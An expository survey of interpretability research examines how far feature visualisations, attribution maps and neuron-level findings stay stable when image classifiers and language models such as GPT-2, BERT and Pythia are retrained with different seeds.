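If a visualisation explains how a network recognises cats, the network should process that visualisation much as it processes photographs of cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They made a visualisation for each class output, fed it back into the network and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the value for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the value for photographs of different classes.

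In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. Similarity rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features, but argue that it should resemble them in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. They conclude that the visualisations don't explain how the network processes photographs.

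The scale may exaggerate the failure, because photographs of different classes share lighting, colours and backgrounds that no visualisation has. A cat visualisation could contain information about cats and still score 0 because it is not a photograph. Comparing photographs of cats with visualisations of both cats and aeroplanes would separate a lack of information about the class from the general difference between visualisations and photographs. The test also covers only class outputs, whereas Olah and colleagues checked visualisations of curve detectors against photographs and synthetic curves.

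Geirhos and colleagues also prove limits that hold for any method of this type. They treat a neuron as a function from images to numbers between 0 and 1 and assume an ideal visualisation, which reveals the images with the highest and lowest activation and both values. Someone predicting the activation for a new image can then guess halfway between the two values and be wrong by at most half the range. For general neural networks, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another network function with the same two images and values for which the rule's error is large. The visualisation doesn't even guarantee that someone can tell whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

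Two neurons in retrained networks could have the same feature visualisation but respond very differently to ordinary photographs. The functions x and x²⁰ are a one-dimensional example. Between 0 and 1, both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. But at x = 0.9, the first equals 0.9 and the second about 0.12.

These theorems concern the worst case. Neurons in trained networks may be much more regular, and researchers who also look at photographs have more information than the theorems assume. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always combining them with other evidence.

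### What a resemblance can prove

*Curve Detectors*, another article in the Circuits series, suggests that people sometimes disagree about whether a neuron detects something because they have different claims in mind. Comparisons between networks have the same problem. One good example, even one found by a manual search, is enough to show that AlexNet can learn a high-low frequency detector, but showing that most features recur requires choosing the features before looking at the second network and reporting those without a counterpart.

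Someone who searches hundreds of visualisations for the best match to a given one will often find a similar image by chance. The regulariser makes such matches more likely, because applying the same colour statistics, penalties and random shifts to every neuron gives even unrelated neurons' visualisations a similar style. People also readily find meaning in these images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that visualisations of random directions in a layer often seemed interpretable, though less often than those of single neurons.

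An experiment could control for most of this. Researchers would generate several images of each neuron from different starting noise, then find its counterpart in the retrained network without using these images, for example by correlating activations on photographs. People who don't know which images belong together would rate their similarity. Ratings for images of the same neuron in one network would indicate the highest similarity to expect between counterparts, and ratings for randomly paired neurons would indicate how much similarity comes from the regulariser.

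Researchers can compare curve detectors without using optimised pictures. Olah and colleagues drew synthetic curves at many orientations and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. Running the same curves through retrained networks would show how many neurons in each network respond only to curves, and whether together they cover every orientation.

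## Attribution maps from retrained networks

Attribution maps are easier to compare across networks than hidden neurons are. Retrained classifiers take the same photographs as input, so researchers can compare their maps pixel by pixel without first matching up their neurons. The comparison matters most when researchers use a network to learn about the world. Woerl and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to predict the course of a disease from tissue samples, where researchers use attribution maps to see which visible features of the tissue predict it. If the map from an equally accurate retrained network highlights different features, a map from one network is a poor basis for a medical hypothesis.

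### How the methods score pixels

Most of the experiments use one or more of seven methods. Three of them appeared earlier: input gradients, which measure the effect of a small change in each pixel, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compare the image with a baseline. Researchers normally take the gradient of the logit, because the gradient of the probability shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain. The other four work as follows:

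- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps.
- SHAP estimates how much a pixel or region changes the output, on average, when it joins different subsets of the others.
- LIME divides the image into patches of similar colour and texture, hides random sets of patches, and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible. Each patch's weight in the linear model is its score.
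- Grad-CAM uses the activation maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last. It averages the gradient for each channel over all positions, adds up the activation maps with these averages as weights, and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

Of the seven, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT lack implementation invariance, so their maps can differ even between functionally equivalent networks.

### Signal and noise in thirty networks

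Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies each of three classifiers (VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101) on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of ten clearly different ImageNet classes such as tench, golf balls and churches. The copies differed in their starting weights and in the random choice of training batches. The ResNet18 copies trained on Imagenette had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%.

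For each image, the researchers averaged the 30 maps and also computed how much each pixel's score varied between networks. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where μ is the average map, σ is the map of standard deviations, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. These are the averages over Imagenette validation images, with a last column that follows from the ResNet18 values and the averaging rule explained further down:

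| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | ResNet18 networks to average for a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 9 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 10 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 27 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 3 |
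| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 | 1 |

A ratio of 1 means that the shared map and the variation between networks are equally large. For ResNet18's input gradients, the variation is 70% larger than the shared map. Only Grad-CAM exceeds 1, but even top-layer Grad-CAM has a ratio of just 0.82 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10.

The ratio r also gives a rough idea of how similar two networks' maps are. If the networks vary independently around the average map, the cosine similarity of two maps is about r²/(1 + r²). This formula gives 0.26 for ResNet18's gradients, 0.13 for SHAP and 0.85 for top-layer Grad-CAM.

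The maps vary in which larger areas they highlight, as well as in fine-grained speckle. Woerl and colleagues show a photograph of a golf ball for which the areas highlighted in single networks' maps barely overlap with those in the average map. They picked such examples by hand to show that large differences occur, so the examples don't indicate how common those differences are. The ratios in the table cover the whole validation set, or a random sample of it for the slower methods.

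Grad-CAM's lead may be partly an artefact of the ratio. Gradients can be positive or negative, so unrelated gradient maps cancel out when averaged. Standard Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, so its maps cannot cancel out. If every pixel's score were an independent random number between 0 and 1, the networks would agree on nothing, but the mean would be 0.5, the standard deviation 0.29 and the ratio 1.73. So if Woerl and colleagues used standard Grad-CAM, ratios of 1.17 or even 1.59 (for top-layer Grad-CAM with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10) are weak evidence that the networks agree about location. Correlating the maps would avoid the problem, because correlation subtracts each map's mean. The researchers also checked their results with structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. It ranked the methods similarly, except that LIME did somewhat worse, but the check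 used only four images.

Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method that picks out exactly what a particular model relies on may make differences between models more visible. If retrained networks use different evidence, an accurate method has to give different maps. The ratio measures how far one network's map generalises to other networks, not how well it describes the network it came from, so SHAP's low ratio doesn't show that it is a bad method.

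### Depth, width and starting weights

To find out which design choices affect the noise, Woerl and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They varied the number of layers from one to four and the number of filters from 4 to 128, trained 20 networks for each combination, and measured the ratio for input gradients.

Nonlinearity had the largest effect. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small area, sharply lowered the ratio. The ratio increased roughly in proportion to the square root of the network's width, as one would expect if the gradient averaged many partly independent paths. Deeper networks had lower ratios.

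One-layer linear classifiers had by far the highest ratios. Their loss is convex, so training has no separate minima to settle in. This result is consistent with training noise coming from runs that settle in different minima, but Woerl and colleagues point out that it is also consistent with nonlinear layers amplifying small numerical differences.

The effect of depth may not extend to other methods. ResNet101 is much deeper than ResNet18, and its gradients are noisier on both datasets. But it has higher ratios for top-layer Grad-CAM on Imagenette (3.17 against 2.36) and for SmoothGrad and LIME on CIFAR-10.

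Other changes to training had modest effects. Replacing Adam and a fast learning-rate schedule with ordinary stochastic gradient descent gave a ratio of 0.79 for ResNet18 on Imagenette, so the fast schedule did not cause the noise. Switching from batch normalisation to instance normalisation raised the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.702.

Giving every ResNet18 copy the same starting weights, while the batches still varied, raised the ratio from 0.694 to 0.830. Squaring and inverting these ratios gives the variance between networks relative to the squared size of the average map, which fell by only about 30%, from 2.08 to 1.45. Even that may overstate the effect of the starting weights, because the average map of networks that share a starting point also includes features specific to that starting point. Most of the variation in this experiment seems to have come from the order of the data, or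 from small differences early in training that grew later. Woerl and colleagues don't explain why the ratio with varying starting weights is 0.694 here and 0.589 in their main results, so it is safest to compare ratios only within the same experiment.

### Averaging over networks

Woerl and colleagues propose averaging the maps of independently trained networks. As in their ensemble dreams, averaging n networks leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks independent variation by a factor of √n, so the ratio rises by that factor:

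SNR of the average = √n × SNR of one network.

Raising the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) to 2 requires averaging maps from (2/SNR)² networks, where SNR is the ratio for a single network. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, gradients require 12 networks ((2/0.589)² = 11.5) and SHAP requires 27 ((2/0.386)² = 26.8). If two research groups each averaged maps from this many networks, their averaged maps would have a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

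The number of networks needed is probably somewhat higher, because an average over only 30 networks still contains some noise. If the networks had nothing in common, the measured ratio would be about 1/√30, or 0.18, instead of zero. Correcting for this noise by subtracting 1/30 from the squared ratio lowers the ratio to 0.56 for gradients and 0.34 for SHAP. Reaching a ratio of 2 then takes 13 networks for gradients, barely more than before, and 35 for SHAP, an increase of almost a third.

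The average map describes how networks of this design tend to learn the task from these data, rather than any one network. If some networks recognise tench by the fins and the others by the scales, the average map highlights both, although no network uses both. If a pixel raises the score in half of the networks and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, its average attribution is zero, even though every network depends on it.

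The average of 12 networks' gradient maps is exactly the gradient map of an ensemble that averages their logits, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The same is true of integrated gradients and exact SHAP values if all the networks use the same baseline. The average map therefore explains the ensemble's output. But if a hospital uses only one of the networks, the average map can't be relied on to explain that network's diagnoses, because it may have made a particular diagnosis for reasons that the other 11 don't share.

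Woerl and colleagues also warn that averaging removes only the effects of random choices in training. It does not correct any blind spot that all networks of one architecture share, or the weaknesses of the attribution method itself.

For researchers who cannot train many networks, they recommend top-layer Grad-CAM as the method least affected by training noise. This is reasonable for coarse location, with the caveat about non-negative scores, but they also found cases where two networks' Grad-CAM maps would suggest different interpretations.

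### Initialisation, data order and dropout

In the preprint *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of randomness more systematically. They trained pools of 100 networks. The networks in a pool differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the data, only in the units that dropout switched off, or in all three. They repeated this for five datasets and four batch sizes, training MLPs with two hidden layers on three datasets of tabular measurements, such as 617 acoustic features of spoken letters, and ResNet-20 on the image datasets Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

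They kept the networks in each pool whose accuracy was within a chosen tolerance of the best network's, as an approximation to the Rashomon set. They compared the attributions of every pair of these networks, but only on inputs that both assigned to the same class, so that differences in attribution could not be due solely to different predictions.

They measured top-k overlap, the share of the k most important features that two attributions have in common. One dataset represents handwritten digits by 64 features, so the top 10% is about six. If two networks' attributions have three of those six in common, the overlap is 0.5. They computed the overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features and for four methods: input gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output score backwards through the layers) and occlusion (which covers parts of the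 input).

Varying the starting weights generally gave lower overlap than varying only the data order or dropout, and varying everything gave results similar to varying the starting weights alone. The pattern was similar for all four methods and all four thresholds, but it was clear on tables of measurements and weak on images. The weak effect on images agrees with Woerl and colleagues' finding that fixing the starting weights removes only a modest part of the noise.

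Pools with more good networks did not reliably show larger differences between those networks. On the tabular data, varying only the starting weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance, because accuracy varied more, but these networks differed more in both their predictions and their attributions. On images, loosening the tolerance admitted many more networks but barely changed the overlap between attributions. This suggests that the differences between attributions don't come mainly from including slightly worse networks.

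Apicella and colleagues note that they cannot explain the contrast between tables and images, because they changed the datasets and architectures together. The learning rate could also matter. It was 0.001 for the MLPs and 0.1 for the image networks, and slower training may leave the weights closer to their starting values.

If two rankings are unrelated, the expected overlap of their top 10% is 10%, however many features there are. Having more features only makes the overlap more likely to be close to that figure. This rules out one of their explanations for the contrast, that two maps are more likely to agree by accident on CIFAR-10 because the top 10% contains about 307 values there instead of a handful. A tendency that all the networks share, such as giving more weight to the centre of the image, could raise the overlap, and comparing maps for different photographs would reveal it.

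The conditions that fix the starting weights also all use the same seed, so the results for data order and dropout come from one starting point and might differ somewhat from another. Still, with 100 networks per pool, five datasets and four attribution methods, this is the best evidence here on which random choices matter.

There is less evidence about text. Apicella and colleagues cite Bogaert and colleagues (2024), who found that large language models with similar performance but different training settings could give substantially different explanations for the same inputs. Because the settings differed, this is weaker evidence about retraining than an experiment that changes only the seed. Apicella and colleagues also cite Poiret and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations became more stable as training data increased.

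### Telling two networks apart by their maps

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) reported a much less encouraging result in *Agree to Disagree*. They retrained several kinds of network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on chest X-rays labelled for oedema (fluid in the lungs). They varied the random seed, the order of the data and the dropout rate, and computed SHAP and integrated-gradients maps for each version.

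Instead of measuring how far two networks' maps overlap, they trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to tell from a map which of the two networks it came from. If the classifier's accuracy is M, the consistency of the pair is

C = 1 − 2|M − 0.5|.

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing and gives a consistency of 1. An accuracy of 100% gives 0.

| Model | Data | Method | Consistency | Matching classifier accuracy |
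|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Digits | SHAP | 0.07 | 97% |
| ResNet18 | Digits | SHAP | 0.00 | 100% |
| Support vector machine | Digits | SHAP | 0.94 | 53% |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 | 83% |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 92% |

The last column follows from the formula. A consistency of 0.33 means that the classifier could identify the right network for about five maps in six, not that a third of each map is the same.

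This measure can be zero for networks with almost identical maps. If one network always gives the top-left pixel a score of 0.01 and the other always gives it 0.02, the classifier can identify the network every time, even if all the other pixels have identical scores. Watson and colleagues chose the measure because it detects small differences, but that sensitivity makes it unsuitable for judging whether a doctor would draw different conclusions from the maps.

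Watson and colleagues also examined the differences directly on three random X-rays. Some differences were in the lungs and heart, where they could affect a medical interpretation, and others were in the background. They take this as a sign that the networks learn different sets of causal features and different spurious correlations. That is possible, but the maps alone don't establish it, because two networks could also give different weights to several genuine signs of the same disease.

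The support vector machine's high consistency is expected because training it is a convex problem, so changing the seed or the order of the data should lead to nearly the same solution. This result shows that SHAP can give consistent maps when the model hardly changes, which supports the view that most of the inconsistency in the other rows comes from the networks.

Watson and colleagues also tested this view by measuring how accurately each explanation predicted changes in the network's output and how much the explanation changed when the input changed slightly. Neither measure correlated strongly with consistency (0.4 and −0.3). These correlations are imprecise because they come from so few kinds of model, and a true correlation of 0.4 would not be negligible.

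Combining networks helped only a little. An ensemble of ten small ResNets scored 0.22 on the digits, compared with 0 for a single ResNet18. On the X-rays, an ensemble of three DenseNets scored 0.34, almost the same as a single DenseNet. This is consistent with the averaging rule, because three networks should raise the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of only 1.7, and a measure this sensitive would probably still detect the remaining differences.

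Each figure is based on only two to twelve comparisons. The study is good evidence that retraining changes attribution maps in a recognisable way, but weak evidence about how large the differences are.

### Changing the architecture

When the architecture changes too, the maps might differ because of the new design or only because the network was retrained. To tell these causes apart, a study has to include retrained networks that share one architecture.

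Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared saliency maps from separately trained networks on two collections of chest X-rays, one labelled for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and the other for pneumonia. They compared two InceptionV3 networks to test what they call repeatability, and an InceptionV3 with a DenseNet121 to test what they call reproducibility. They scored each pair of maps by structural similarity, where 1 means the maps are identical.

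They tested eight methods. The highest scores came from XRAI, which adds whole regions of the image one by one according to their integrated gradients:

| X-rays and method | Two InceptionV3 networks | InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, XRAI | 0.643 | 0.487 |
| Pneumothorax, lowest-scoring method | 0.176 (SmoothGrad) | 0.169 (gradients) |
| Pneumonia, XRAI | 0.836 | 0.754 |
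| Pneumonia, lowest-scoring method | 0.270 (SmoothGrad) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) |

For XRAI, retraining accounts for most of the disagreement between maps. On the pneumonia X-rays, similarity falls by 0.164 from a perfect score when only the training run changes, and by a further 0.082 when the architecture changes as well. On the pneumothorax X-rays, the two drops are 0.357 and 0.156. Differences in structural similarity can't strictly be added, but anyone comparing only different architectures would have attributed to the architecture much of the disagreement that retraining alone would have caused. On the pneumothorax X-rays, SmoothGrad and its combination with integrated gradients gave more similar maps across architectures than across training runs of InceptionV3.

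Arun and colleagues judge the methods against two imperfect standards. The lower one is a similarity of 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, but unrelated maps could also score that high. The similarity of maps for different X-rays, which they calculated for another test, would have been a better baseline. The higher standard is the similarity between two networks trained to mark the abnormality itself, 0.976 for pneumothorax and 0.802 for pneumonia. These networks were trained on examples that show where the abnormality is, whereas the classifiers were trained only on whether there is one, so the marking networks' outputs would be expected to match more closely in location. A pneumothorax also takes up little of the image, so the large empty background that two markings share can raise their similarity.

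The comparison used only two copies of InceptionV3, so we can't tell how much the similarity would vary between other pairs. Both copies also started from weights trained on ImageNet, and training from scratch might make the maps less similar.

The conclusion about Grad-CAM changed between two versions of the work. The earlier, shorter paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), calls the method "highly agnostic to model architecture", based on rank correlations for the pneumonia X-rays. In the longer paper, the similarity of Grad-CAM maps across architectures exceeded 0.5 for pneumonia but not for pneumothorax, so the method's stability seems to depend on the task.

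Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) compared more architectures in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. They trained six pretrained image networks to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures seem to people. They trained ten versions of each, using different seeds and data splits. However, they kept the pretrained networks frozen and trained only a small network on top of each one.

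Within each architecture, the average correlation between the ten versions' maps was between 0.78 and 0.99 for Grad-CAM and between 0.76 and 0.88 for LIME. The maps agreed much more than those in Woerl and colleagues' experiments, but this is weak evidence that maps stay similar after retraining, because all ten versions use identical features and can differ only in the weights that combine them.

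Versions of a network can also have similar maps without computing similar functions. For the two VGG networks, the Grad-CAM maps of different versions correlated at 0.99, but the versions' predictions correlated at only 0.84. DenseNet161's predictions were more similar across versions (0.90), but its maps were less similar (0.78). When the features are frozen, Grad-CAM maps appear not to reflect some of the differences between versions.

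Agreement was far lower across architectures. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps of each architecture, which removes most of the variation between versions, and then correlated the averages. The correlations were low to moderate for Grad-CAM and mostly low for LIME. A third method, which covers squares of three sizes around every pixel and records the drop in the prediction, gave correlations near zero, except for 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19, which are two depths of the same design.

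Because of the averaging, differences between versions can't explain much of the disagreement in Grad-CAM and LIME. But the architectures may also have differed in what they predicted. Their predictions correlated with people's ratings at between 0.50 and 0.63, so they could still differ considerably from one another. The VGG networks appeared to predict technical image quality, and their predictions carried almost no information about authenticity once Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality. One of the other networks had also learned its features without labels. LIME's linear models captured only about 40% to 60% of the variance in the networks' outputs, so part of the disagreement between LIME maps could come from the approximation.

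Models whose predictions agree almost perfectly can also have different attribution maps. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared three architectures, some convolutional and some based on attention, on CT scans for lung cancer. Agreement between their predicted probabilities exceeded 0.99, but agreement between their LIME maps was below 0.26. The paper concludes that the models reached the same diagnoses through fundamentally different visual reasoning.

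That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. All three models were highly accurate, and models that are nearly always right and confident will agree on nearly every probability, even if they use different evidence. And because LIME hides patches at random, two runs on the same network can give different maps. Measuring the agreement between repeated runs on one model, and between retrained copies of one architecture, would show how much of the gap between 0.26 and 1 comes from the architectures.

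### Smoother maps and larger regions

Smoothing attribution maps may make them more stable, depending on what one averages over. SmoothGrad averages over noisy versions of the input to a single network, so it removes variation between nearby images but keeps variation specific to that network. When Woerl and colleagues applied it on top of integrated gradients, the ratio fell from 0.70 to 0.68 for ResNet18 on Imagenette and rose from 0.74 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10. A SmoothGrad map can look much cleaner than a raw gradient map but be hardly more likely to recur in a retrained network.

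Averaging over neighbouring pixels can raise the ratio more. If the noise were independent from pixel to pixel and the shared map changed only slowly across the image, averaging over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels would multiply the ratio by four. The ratio for ResNet18's input gradients would rise from 0.59 to 2.36, the same as for top-layer Grad-CAM. In practice the gain is smaller, because some differences between networks extend over large areas and positive and negative scores within a block cancel.

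Smoothing makes a map a less faithful description of the network. A gradient measures how the output would change if one pixel changed, but an average over a block of pixels does not measure this for any of them. In the extreme case, a map with the same score everywhere is perfectly stable but contains no information about the network. Smoothing can therefore make two maps agree by removing the details in which the networks differ.

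Similar doubts apply to region-based methods. XRAI takes its regions from the image, not the network, so any two networks' maps have the same outlines. This probably contributes to XRAI's high repeatability, especially since its maps changed too little to pass Arun and colleagues' test when the team replaced all the trained weights with random ones.

For some purposes, it is better to leave the maps as they are and ask a coarser question about them, such as how much of the attribution falls within a particular organ. Two networks might each place 80% of their positive attribution inside the lungs, one in the upper lobes and the other in the lower lobes. Their maps would barely overlap, yet both would support the claim that the network relies mainly on the lungs. If the lungs fill 30% of the scan, a map unrelated to them would place about 30% of its positive attribution there, so 80% is well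 above chance.

In the lung-cancer study, the LIME maps of the three architectures agreed poorly, but in all three, correct predictions went with attention concentrated inside the lung tissue and false alarms with attention outside it. That pattern may be useful for spotting unreliable predictions even if no single map would recur, but a doctor could not use it to identify which spot in the lung led to a diagnosis.

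Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of disagreement with every average map, such as the standard deviation across networks or how often each feature ranks among the most important. This would distinguish a feature that every network uses moderately from one that half of them use heavily and the rest ignore, which can look the same in the average. They also suggest treating inputs on which good networks strongly disagree as uncertain, instead of presenting a single prediction or explanation for them.

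## Neurons and circuits in retrained language models

Li and colleagues matched neurons across image classifiers by correlating their activations. Researchers can do the same with retrained language models by running them on the same text. The main obstacle is the cost of training many copies, so researchers tend to rely on a few suites of retrained models that other groups have released, most of them small by current standards.

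### Universal neurons in GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) studied neurons in five GPT-2 small and five GPT-2 medium models, trained from different random seeds. The neurons are in the MLP blocks, which alternate with attention in a transformer. GPT-2 medium has 24 MLP blocks with 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in total.

They ran the models on 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) from the Pile, a large collection of English text, and correlated the activations of every neuron in one copy with those of every neuron in the other four, across all layers. For each neuron, they recorded the highest correlation in each of the other copies. This is nearest-counterpart matching, so several neurons can share a counterpart.

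For a baseline, they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which replaces the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, and searched for the best match among these mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is the average, over the four other copies, of

(best correlation with a neuron) − (best correlation with a random mixture).

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled. Subtracting the baseline makes the criterion strict. A neuron that correlates at 0.85 with its counterpart fails if a random mixture of neurons reaches 0.40, because the excess is only 0.45. Such a neuron may mostly follow a broad pattern that affects the whole layer.

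In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons. But Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, so size can't fully explain the difference. These two models differ in their training data, their use of dropout and how they encode a token's position.

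Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron with the neurons in four other copies of the model, and its highest correlation was similar in each copy. The highest and lowest of the four values differed by 0.049 on average, and by 0.105 for universal neurons. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

### What the universal neurons do

Most universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect if each detects one specific thing. Non-universal neurons usually have inputs that follow a bell curve. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Training penalised large weights in these models, so universal neurons are probably useful enough to outweigh the penalty.

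Gurnee and colleagues used several hundred automated tests to sort many of the universal neurons into families. The most common are unigram neurons, which respond to one token (a word or word fragment) and are mostly in the first two layers. These include alphabet neurons, which respond to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. The team found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, or to grammatical properties such as negation and plurals. Another family responds to topics and contexts, including medical text and places in Canada or Japan.

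A neuron's output weights show which next tokens it makes more or less likely. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and suppression neurons lower it. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common after the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Retrained copies can therefore have very similar numbers of each type at each depth, even though most of their individual neurons don't match.

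Gurnee and colleagues tested two other roles by intervening on the network. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has large output weights but almost no direct effect on the scores of individual tokens. When they increased its activity, the final normalisation step shrank all the scores, which made the model less certain of its prediction. Other neurons can effectively switch off an attention head by directing its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, from which most heads copy very little. They ran these experiments on one copy of GPT-2 medium and repeated the uncertainty test on one copy of GPT-2 small. The results are good evidence of what these neurons do, but they don't show that every retrained copy has such neurons.

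### Why a low percentage can hide shared features

Two copies of a model could represent the same features and still have almost no matching neurons. Suppose a layer in each copy has 4,000 neurons and represents the same 3,000 independent features. Each neuron sums ten of these features with equal weight, chosen at random in each copy separately. Two neurons that share five features have a correlation of 0.5, but a neuron's closest match in the other copy will typically share only two, for a correlation of about 0.2.

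No neuron in this example would be universal, although the two layers carry the same information. A suitable weighted sum of a layer's neurons could normally recover any of the 3,000 features, but neuron matching would find only the features that have a dedicated neuron in both copies.

Gurnee and colleagues consider their low percentage further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour. Superposition would produce a low percentage, but the percentage would also be low if the copies had learned different features. Correlations between neurons can't distinguish these cases, which is one reason to compare SAE latents instead.

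Many universal neurons also have near-duplicates in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of the text. Very few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights, so they may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones.

### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. They correlated neurons over 5 million tokens after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, which is a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. They used the same excess correlation but applied it to each pair of copies separately. This table gives the percentage of universal neurons, averaged over pairs, for three thresholds of excess correlation:

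| Training steps | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

Most universal neurons appear in the first quarter of training. The percentage of neurons that count as universal depends far more on the threshold than on further training. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 makes that percentage nearly five times as large.

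More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. In the last two layers, the figure was above 90%, while neurons in the middle layers were less stable.

Nandan and colleagues then set the output of all universal neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Li and colleagues had left a similar experiment to future work. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially and raised the loss. Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the non-universal neurons had only a minimal effect.

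If that is right, about 94% of the MLP neurons hardly matter, and explaining the other 6% would explain nearly everything the MLP blocks do. The result needs replication, and it is hard to reconcile with Gurnee and colleagues' view that studying a subset of neurons ignores most of the network's computation.

The harm from removing universal neurons may also come from only a few of them. It was by far the largest in the first layer, where many neurons respond to single words and every later layer depends on the output. Removing neurons that respond to the beginning-of-text marker could disturb the many attention heads that rely on that marker. Nandan and colleagues suggest removing one family of neurons at a time, which would help show which neurons cause the harm.

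### What varies between seeds

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (*The MultiBERTs*, 2021) released 25 copies of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, trained with different starting weights and data orders. They distinguish claims about one trained model, which they call an artifact, from claims about the procedure that produced it, including the architecture, the data and the way of choosing starting weights. A result from a single copy supports only a claim about the artifact.

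Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in copies of BERT pretrained with different random seeds. They trained small classifiers on top of each copy to work out whom a pronoun refers to, then measured how strongly the answers followed the proportions of men and women in 60 occupations. Accuracy was nearly the same for all copies, at 62.6% ± 1.2%, but the correlation with the occupational statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the pretraining seed. Some of the variation came from training the classifiers, though Sellam and colleagues attribute a large part to pretraining. Someone who studied only one copy could have concluded that BERT has almost no such bias or a strong one, depending on the copy.

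The Multi-Bootstrap is a method for drawing conclusions about a training procedure. It repeatedly samples both the seeds and the test examples, with replacement, and recomputes the result. One analysis used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias by training on text with swapped pronouns, either from the start or only in a short extra phase. Training from the start gave a lower average correlation (0.192 compared with 0.256), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The evidence would have looked stronger if only one source of chance had been considered. The p-value was 0.005 when only the seeds were resampled and the 60 occupations were treated as fixed, and 0.053 when only the occupations were resampled.

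The PolyPythias are a similar suite for models that predict the next token, with ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 154 checkpoints per run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on multiple-choice tests is generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers vary much more. On two science tests, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, two copies give the same answer to about 62.5% of questions.

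Agreement was higher early in training, with a kappa of about 0.7 after 1,000 steps. The researchers suspect that all the copies started with the same incorrect default answer, so the higher agreement probably didn't come from the models learning the same things.

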